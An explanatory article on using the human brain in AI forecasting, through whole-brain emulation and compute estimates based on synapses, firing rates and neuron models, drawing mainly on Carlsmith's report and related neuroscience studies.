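# Brain emulation and brain-based compute estimates in AI forecasting

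## Neurons, operations and the two uses of the brain in forecasting

The human brain is the only known system that does the whole range of human mental work, and people who try to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans have used it in two ways. Some treat it as something to copy through whole-brain emulation, which aims to map a brain's wiring, record its activity and run the result as a program. Others use it as a measure, estimating how much computation the brain does and asking when computers will supply that much at an affordable price. Both approaches start from neurons and express the brain's computation in the same unit.

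### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that bring signals in, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals out (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy). Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on the two sides, which produces a voltage. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to its endings.

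The axon's endings meet other cells at junctions called synapses. A typical synapse connects the axon of one neuron to a dendrite of another across a very thin gap. An arriving spike can release chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross the gap and open channels on the far side. This raises or lowers the second neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one of the ways brains learn.

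The brain also uses signals other than spikes. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread more widely and alter the activity of whole groups of neurons, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia may do more than maintenance. Researchers still disagree about how much of this a model has to include.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from Azevedo and colleagues, who in 2009 reduced the brains of four men to a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that carried a marker protein for neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that with only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same technique on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with no overlap between the individual counts in the two studies. The women's brains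 were lighter, but within that group weight did not track the number of neurons, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* used another counting method and found Azevedo's count outside the cerebellum to be within the normal range. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, because the lowest and highest estimates of the average, 61 and 99 billion, differ by less than a factor of two, while other quantities in this subject are uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

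Synapse counts are less certain because they rest on extrapolation. AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurement of synapse density outside the cortex, so its *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates the total from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Sampling studies of the neocortex give about 20 billion neurons with some 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. (Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated 1.5 × 10^14.) The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If synapses are spread in proportion to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, or 1.8 × 10^14. If they are spread in proportion to energy use, it has about 2.3 times as many, or 3.2 × 10^14.

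Neurons also vary widely in how many synapses they have, so there is no typical neuron to multiply by. The most common neurons, the small granule cells of the cerebellum, have a handful of synapses each, while a Purkinje cell in the same structure can have 200,000. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) collected published averages ranging from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron, the highest from a small sample of cortex. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 synapses each would make roughly 10^14 in total, and 10,000 each would make roughly 10^15. Carlsmith adopts these totals as the ends of his range in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

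The brain runs on about 20 watts. Anders Sandberg used that figure in 2016 to calculate the physical limits on the brain's computing, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

### FLOP, FLOP/s, training and running

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per second. The two are easy to confuse in print, and much of the literature on brains and computers depends on distinguishing them.

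In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, did 4 × 10^17. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that running a simple model of a mouse brain takes around 10^14 FLOP/s, and that a single Blackwell Ultra, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2025, can calculate that fast. Their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a rate 50 to 100 times higher for the same animal, so the comparison is rough. The chip still could not hold the model, because it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the mouse brain would need one to two terabytes.

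A computer needs adequate memory and communication as well as FLOP/s, because its arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the data or move it to them in time. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are adequate, so nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether a particular machine would suffice.

The other distinction is between making an AI model and using it. A modern AI system learns its behaviour from examples. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes this process for the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The model starts with random settings and predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the settings whenever the prediction is wrong. The total FLOP spent on this process is the training compute, and the FLOP spent on running the finished model is the inference compute.

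Training a network takes far more compute than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times more. A V100 working at its full rate would need a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the image and a little over a day to do the training. Training takes so much compute because it consists of running the system again and again. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games in training.

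### Copying a brain

People use "simulation" and "emulation" loosely, and confusing the two can make a forecast wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

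Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the patterns of the text and can write convincing new entries in the author's style, with the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the author's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not help, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain, and many different brains could have written the same pages. Schons applies the distinction to language models in general and calls them simulations, however well they perform.

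A program can emulate the brain at one level of detail and only simulate it at another. Suppose a program reproduces which neuron fires when, and why, but replaces the ion channels inside each neuron with a simple rule. It emulates the brain at the level of spikes but only simulates it at the level of channels. Whether that is enough depends on whether anything important happens below the level of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as an open empirical question, with expert opinion on the detail required ranging from neuron-by-neuron reconstruction down to individual molecules.

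To stop the word from covering everything, they set minimum criteria. On the website's wording, a minimal brain emulation must:

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, that is, a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses;
- include different types of cell;
- use at least point neurons, which ignore the cell's shape and sum all its inputs in one place;
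- operate at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets these conditions may still be a poor likeness of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain. The website's list, as worded, also omits learning, so a program that can't form new memories could qualify as an emulation. Such a program would interest neuroscientists a great deal, but it would be much less useful as a substitute for a human worker, which is what most forecasts of human-level AI are about.

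The full report sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, while the website version sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. "Whole brain" below refers to the 90% threshold.

### The brain as a yardstick

The second use of the brain asks for no likeness at all. In outline the argument runs:

1. The human brain performs human-level cognition.
2. Some number of FLOP/s expresses the computation that this takes.
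3. A computer with that many FLOP/s, given suitable software, could do the same.
4. Trends in the price and speed of hardware show when that many FLOP/s will be affordable.

From these premises a forecaster gets a date after which lack of hardware no longer stands in the way.

"Cognition" here means performance on tasks. Carlsmith considers only inputs and outputs, setting aside consciousness and personal identity. His examples include reading the description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average reviewer would. He also assumes that ordinary, non-quantum computers can in principle do all the tasks on his list. Some philosophers and scientists, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, dispute this, and Carlsmith does not try to answer them.

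Brain-based compute estimates don't assume that brains do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge across the river is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you could become confident that, say, 100,000 bricks would do the same job, but you wouldn't learn the smallest number that could work, because you studied only one bridge. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear meaning until the person asking says what they want to know. Carlsmith thinks the same of phrases like "the FLOP/s equivalent of the brain", and asks only what rate would be enough.

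Even a sound brain-based figure may therefore overestimate the compute AI needs. On its own, that would make the hardware date too late, but the third premise's condition, "given suitable software", has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

The best-known early forecasts of this kind came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, who projected when affordable computers would reach the brain's capacity. Both recognized that the hardware would also need software. Moravec held that computer power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software. Their answers to the software problem are further claims, which a chart of falling hardware prices does not support.

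Carlsmith's figures show how large the gap is. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. In 2020, ten V100s could reach that rate for about $100,000 and Fugaku could reach 400 times that rate, but nobody had a program that would make either system do what a person does.

The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a biological example of the same point. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computing power is no obstacle, since according to Schons a modern laptop can comfortably run models of insect brains, which have hundreds of times as many neurons. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could not point to a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and in 2025 Schons still described the behaviour of the best models as limited and often inaccurate. More data may not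 be enough to solve the problem. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and manipulate every part. The methods found interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip organised its processing.

The two uses of the brain correspond to two ways of getting the software. Emulation would copy it from a working brain. Nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks, but somebody would have to scan it and learn how its parts behave. Machine learning produces the software by training, which uses computation and data to create programs that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecaster who expects AI to come from training should therefore look for the date when people can afford to train a brain-sized system, rather than the date when they can afford to run one. Because training consists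 of running the system many times, an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run it still helps to estimate the FLOP needed to train it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 Biological Anchors report on this link. The link doesn't establish how much training, or what kind, produces which abilities. Carlsmith called that question centrally important and assumed no particular answer to it.

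## Counting synapses and spikes

One way to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the brain is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. The hard part is deciding how much detail the model needs, since simulating every molecule would take far more computing power than any machine has.

Carlsmith decides which details a model of the brain can leave out by looking at the signals between cells. Events inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only by changing what that neuron sends to other cells. A model that responds to incoming signals as the neuron would can therefore replace it, even if the model skips most of the chemistry inside. He then adds up the compute needed for standard signalling (what a spike does at a synapse, and whether the receiving neuron fires), for learning,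 and for all other kinds of signal.

### The main product

The core of the estimate is the number of synapses multiplied by the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second and by the FLOP needed to model each spike's effect there.

| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

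Carlsmith estimates the compute for firing decisions separately, allowing between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, depending on the neuron model. The total again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, though computation in the dendrites could push it much higher. The match between the two ranges is not independent confirmation. He started from one FLOP per spike, noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications, and rounded heavily throughout. He says that his "low" and "high" values are neither principled nor fully independent.

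Ralph Merkle in 1989, Nick Bostrom in 1998, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 and Max Tegmark in 2017 all did some version of this multiplication and reached similar totals. Their agreement adds little support, because a flaw in the basic approach would make all of them wrong. Estimates of this type run from about 10^12 to 10^17 in various units, and they differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates.

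### How often neurons fire

The firing rate is harder to estimate than the synapse count. Bostrom assumed about 100 spikes a second, Merkle about 10, and Carlsmith 0.1 to 1.

Researchers have driven some human cortical neurons in tissue slices to more than 300 spikes a second. But recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He used lower rates, mainly because of energy constraints.

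The energy argument comes from the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who in 2003 calculated how much spiking the cortex's energy supply can support. Each spike lets ions across the neuron's membrane, and pumps powered by ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, then move them back. According to AI Impacts, brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP molecules. Lennie estimated that about 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules a minute, or 6.5 × 10^18 a second, are available to reverse the effects of spikes. One spike uses 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, so one spike from each of the cortex's 1.9 × 10^10 neurons uses about 4.2 × 10^19. Dividing the supply per second by this amount gives 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

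Lennie also tried values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, and got an average rate of 0.94 spikes per second. He estimated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does.

These figures are for the cortex only. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends them to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. The cortex makes up 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, so a cortical average of 0.16 spikes a second implies a whole-brain average of 0.16 × 0.8 / 0.44, or 0.29. A cortical average of one spike a second implies 1.8. AI Impacts gives a final range of 0.1 to 2 and describes its own reasoning as relatively weak.

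Direct recordings give higher firing rates than the energy estimate. In the studies that AI Impacts collected, neurons in the visual areas of cats averaged 3 to 4 spikes a second, and those of macaques 14 to 18. But electrodes easily miss neurons that rarely fire, perhaps 90% of the total. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* likewise describes its own data as probably dominated by large cells with high firing rates. Dividing the recorded rates by ten to correct for the missed neurons gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes a second, in line with the energy estimate, but the correction is a rough guess.

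Estimates of the energy used per spike also differ. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives average rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second and 1.19 × 10^8 ATP molecules per spike, about a twentieth of Lennie's figure. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure leaves out the effects on receiving neurons, which take more energy than the spikes themselves. With those effects included, the total is still less than a fifth of Lennie's. The data are a reason not to treat one spike a second as a firm ceiling, although they come from rodents, whose neurons may be a poor guide to human ones. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 spikes a second is possible, though Lennie would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. That average would raise the top of the range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

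### What one spike costs to model

If a spike only changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, a computer can model it with one addition. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be imprecise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Christof Koch put the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith therefore guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

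The upper figure of 100 has less support. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, budgeted 40 FLOP per spike for the way a synapse's channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, which the single addition ignores. The rest is a margin for other things that might matter, such as randomness in neurotransmitter release. The probability that a spike triggers release ranges from under 10% at some sites to over 90% at others. Carlsmith expects that a random draw, which takes little compute, would capture this. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, thought it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

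### What would raise the estimate

The biggest increase comes from updating every synapse at every time step, as many brain simulations do. Counting only spikes assumes that idle synapses need no computation. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, so even at one FLOP per update the total is at least 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. He treats this as an engineering problem, and a cortical simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built in 2009 gives that view some support, because it updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Shorter steps would increase the total further. Neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and a model with that precision at every synapse would need a hundred times as much computation as one with millisecond steps. The owl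 may be a special case, or its neurons may reach that precision by combining many less precise inputs.

Learning might also require a lot of compute, since nobody knows how the brain does it. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover it. Some of the changes are very slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (small outgrowths where many synapses sit) disappear and form over two weeks, so modelling each change could take a great deal of compute without adding much to a budget based on 10^14 spikes a second. Existing synapses change strength more often, but the usual models of this need little compute. In a Hebbian rule, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and an update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes roughly twice as much compute as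 running the network without learning. Lennie also estimates that standard signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy. If energy use roughly tracks computation, learning would less than double the total.

The argument from slowness is incomplete, because a synapse that rarely changes may still have to track its recent activity constantly to determine when to change, and some forms of learning depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. The learning rules could also be more complex than the Hebbian one. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse contains several variables interacting on different timescales, which would help keep new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that such a synapse would take 2 to 30 times as much compute as one with a single variable. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain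 might also adjust its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties, but he doesn't think ignorance alone is a reason to choose a higher estimate.

He makes a similar argument about slow chemical signals. Neuropeptides, which are larger molecules than ordinary neurotransmitters, spread to whole groups of neurons, and a nerve ending may need around 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Because these signals are rare, slow and shared by many neurons, modeling them should take fewer operations per second than modeling millions of separate signals between individual cells. Adam Marblestone and Eve Marder both gave good replies. Marblestone pointed out that there may be so many slow processes that they add up. Marder said that slow and fast processes interact in real nervous systems, and that people separate them partly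 because of the limits of experiments and computers.

Glia now seem less of a problem for the estimate than they once did. Textbooks used to give ten glial cells for every neuron, but better counts put the ratio at about one to one, and Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if each glial cell took as much compute to model as a neuron, the total would roughly double at most. Glia can still matter to behaviour. In zebrafish, some seem to accumulate evidence that what the fish is doing isn't working, and then make it change its behaviour. But a process like this can take little compute to model even if it is essential to behaviour.

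The argument is weakest for gap junctions, the channels through which some neurons pass current directly to each other. Current can flow through them at any moment, so a model may have to update them at every time step, or about a thousand times a second. A chemical synapse needs only about one update a second, so gap junctions would have to be about a thousand times rarer to need the same total compute. Neuroscientists believe gap junctions are much less common than chemical synapses, but Carlsmith mostly relies on his impression that experts treat them as minor.

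Much of the disagreement among the experts Carlsmith interviewed is about where the burden of proof lies. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador September 12 2019*, Zador distinguished the detail needed to understand mechanisms and disease from the detail needed to replicate intelligence, and he expected simple neuron models to be adequate for the latter. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, so anyone proposing a simple model has to justify it. Eric Jonas thought researchers were too quick to believe that the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning. Stephen Larson, who worked on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, preferred to plan for the most demanding case until someone shows which details can be left out. Carlsmith warns that the more than 30 experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and that the way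 he found them may have favoured low estimates.

### What would lower it

Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by having many of them do the same job. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent one variable, probably because a single neuron can't do it robustly. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. A digital computer doesn't have this noise to average out. If it could track the ten variables directly, most individual spikes would make no difference to the result, and an estimate that includes compute for every spike would be far too high. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further work.

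Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip shows how large the error could be. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for brains, and the method's estimate for them could instead be too low if something below the level of synapses matters.

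Carlsmith finds the reasons for a smaller number more convincing than those for a larger one. He also admits that it is generally easier to argue that a compute budget is sufficient than that it is necessary.

### Why counting neurons is not enough

The product above counts synapses and spikes. A simpler approach would be to count neurons and assume that more neurons mean more ability. This still looked plausible in 2013, when *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reported that human brains have about three times as many neurons as gorilla and orangutan brains, and repeated the suggestion that human abilities might simply reflect having more neurons than any other species.

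A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of the African elephant, three times the human average. Elephants have good long-term memories, but according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* they do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point to the location of the neurons as the explanation. About 251 billion, or 97.5%, are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only 5.6 billion neurons.

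Cortical neurons therefore look like a better guide. Humans have about 16 billion, which *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) calls the highest number recorded in any mammal. But *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study individuals varied by 100% or more. The lowest count was 7.2 billion. If that is accurate, that person had only about 30% more cortical neurons than an elephant, so the number alone probably doesn't explain the difference in ability.

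The human cerebellum raises the same difficulty. It has about 69 billion neurons, 80% of the brain's total, but makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. A forecaster would therefore assign 80% of the brain's computation to the cerebellum if they allocated it by neuron count, but less than 10% if they allocated it by energy use. A very small number of people have no cerebellum. In some reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected, but others have serious problems with movement or thinking. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum in his estimate because he wants a figure that covers everything people can do, and some skills, such as surgery or calligraphy, probably depend on it.

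### Parameters and synapses

A popular shortcut compares the number of synapses in the brain with the number of parameters in an AI model, which are the values adjusted during training. In a typical example, the Hacker News user throwup238 starts from a piece of brain tissue with 57,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, scales up to 2.6 × 10^14 synapses for a whole brain, and allows one parameter for each. This is about 140 times the 1.8 × 10^12 parameters rumoured for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. The commenter then decides that one parameter per synapse is too few and allows at least ten ion channels per synapse and ten parameters per channel, which raises the estimate at least a hundredfold without any new evidence about brains or language models.

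The one-to-one version assumes that a single number describes everything a synapse has learned, and that the brain stores what it learns only in synapses. Both assumptions are common in neuroscience, but Benna and Fusi's model contradicts the first and Kording's suggestion about ion channels contradicts the second. If either the model or the suggestion is right, a synapse count understates how much the brain has to store.

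Counting synapses could also overstate the brain's size, because synapses may hold very little information. The estimates Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit per synapse to at least 4.7 bits, whereas computers often store a parameter in 16 bits. Measured in bits of storage, the brain in the forum comment would be between 2 and 42 times the size of the rumoured GPT-4, rather than 140 times. This comparison is also crude, since a trained model may not make good use of all 16 bits.

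A parameter is a stored number, while a synapse is a physical device that stores a value and also acts on it. Marblestone says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place, while a conventional computer may need many extra operations to find and update what it has stored. A computer can also use the same parameter many times. Networks that process images commonly apply the same few parameters at every position in the picture, whereas a synapse only ever connects the same two cells.

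The number of parameters doesn't determine how much computation a model does per second. A network with 1.8 × 10^12 parameters that used each one once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, would perform 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s when producing a little over 70 tokens per second. The simplest version of the mechanistic method gives the same figure for 2.6 × 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike per second.

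## How much computation a single neuron does

Multiplying synapses by spikes leaves out the computation needed to determine whether the receiving neuron fires. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected this amount to be negligible because the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. But Carlsmith points out that a neuron model often updates a thousand times a second or more, while a synapse may need computation only when a spike arrives. The neuron model's higher update rate roughly offsets the smaller number of neurons, so the choice of model can change the total a great deal.

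### Neuron models of rising detail

The leaky integrate-and-fire model describes a neuron by its voltage alone:

τ dV/dt = E − V + RI

Here V is the voltage, E its resting value, I the current from the synapses and R the resistance of the membrane. Without input, V drifts back towards E, and the time constant τ sets the speed. If τ is 20 milliseconds, 37% of any disturbance remains after 20 milliseconds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. A computer can advance the model by one millisecond with a subtraction, two additions, a multiplication and a comparison. The model captures how inputs add up and fade. It leaves out ion channels and dendrites, and it can't produce the bursts of spikes that some neurons fire.

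In *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003), Eugene Izhikevich added a second variable, u, which pulls the voltage down after activity:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the model resets v to c and adds d to u. With different values of a, b, c and d, it reproduces the firing of the known types of cortical neuron, including those that burst. No term in the equations represents a particular ion channel.

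The model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 does represent the channels:

C dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of its channels, and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows its own voltage-dependent equation. Spikes arise from these equations without a separate rule, but the model treats the whole cell as a single point.

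*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares the efficiency of spiking neuron models. *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, a blog post about Izhikevich's own model, lists his figures for simulating one millisecond: 5 FLOP for integrate-and-fire, 13 for his model and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. The Hodgkin-Huxley figure is for ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds at 120 FLOP each.

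The gap between 13 and 1,200 is less certain than it looks. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long worked out how small each model's time steps must be for accurate results. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models needed about the same amount as each other. Researchers had long relied on the 2004 ranking. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) list the belief that Hodgkin-Huxley requires a prohibitive amount of computation among the statements that the field had widely accepted for over a decade.

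Compartment models also represent the cell's shape. They divide the cell into electrically distinct parts, each with its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbouring parts. In 2011, Hay and colleagues published a well-known model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are large neurons with long, branching dendrites. The model has 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel. If each compartment needed as much computation as one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the cell would take about 770,000 FLOP per millisecond. That is probably too low, since the Hodgkin-Huxley model has only two types of gated channel.

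### What dendrites compute

A point neuron model adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive on the cell. In a real neuron, the location matters because dendrites can amplify or suppress combinations of inputs before they reach the cell body.

For example, a neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't compute "exclusive or", a function that gives a yes when exactly one of two inputs is active. If either input alone is enough to cross the threshold, both together will cross it too. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which dendrites seem to compute this function. Some dendritic calcium spikes are largest when the stimulus is just strong enough to trigger them and shrink when it is stronger, so one input can cause a large response and two inputs a small one.

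The same review describes a 2003 result by Poirazi and Mel, who found that predicting a pyramidal cell's average firing rate took a two-layer artificial network. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second the threshold at the cell body. Predicting individual spikes turned out to take a much larger network.

### Training a network to imitate a cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the behaviour of the 639-compartment model. They stimulated the model with random input spikes, up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses each active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each active four times a second. The model fired about once a second on average.

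The researchers wrote the input as a grid of zeros and ones, with one row per synapse and one column per millisecond. They trained a neural network to take a stretch of this grid and predict the cell's voltage and whether it was firing. They then tested the network on simulations they had kept out of the training.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit imitated with a score of 0.997. For the pyramidal cell, a network with one layer of 128 units scored 0.977, while one with seven layers of 128 units scored 0.991 and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

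These scores make the networks look more accurate than they are, because the cell is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. To turn the network's output into definite spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues accepted false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two for every real spike. Some of these may be real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a false alarm and a missed spike.

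Most of the need for depth came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel at excitatory synapses. The current through them depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs can interact over a longer time. When the researchers removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.991. A single unit was still not enough, so other parts of the cell also add some complexity.

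The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers, depending on the accuracy wanted. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the accuracy of these networks had almost levelled off at four layers.

### Why a neuron is not worth a deep network

People soon began using the result to convert between biological and artificial neurons. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, says that simulating one cortical neuron took 600 to 900 artificial ones, about the number in five to seven layers of 128 units. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, concluded that people who overlook this will probably underestimate animal brains relative to artificial networks.

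The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the networks imitated a computer model of a rat neuron under random stimulation and were not tested on recordings from a living cell. A real neuron could be harder to imitate if the model leaves out something important, though imitating the useful part of its behaviour could be easier if random input produces behaviour that rarely matters in a working brain.

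The size of the network also depends on its design. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound, because they tried only two kinds of network and training may have missed smaller solutions. Their seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes another network of the same kind with four layers of 40 units. It has 31 million parameters, mainly because it divides time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. The second network therefore gives a smaller estimate for the neuron than the first when measured in units, but a larger one when measured in parameters.

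Most of the network's weights also don't correspond to anything the neuron learns. The researchers interpret learning as changing only the input layer, which represents the synapses, while the deeper layers describe the fixed way this type of cell responds. Many cells of the same type could share those deeper layers, which would save memory, but a computer would still have to do the arithmetic for each cell.

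Finally, reproducing a neuron's spikes is different from performing its function. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, though not all. In a simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts spikes, which suggests that they don't generally depend on the exact timing of each one. A model can also predict spikes accurately without capturing the neuron's function, which Carlsmith compares to predicting the sounds, volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

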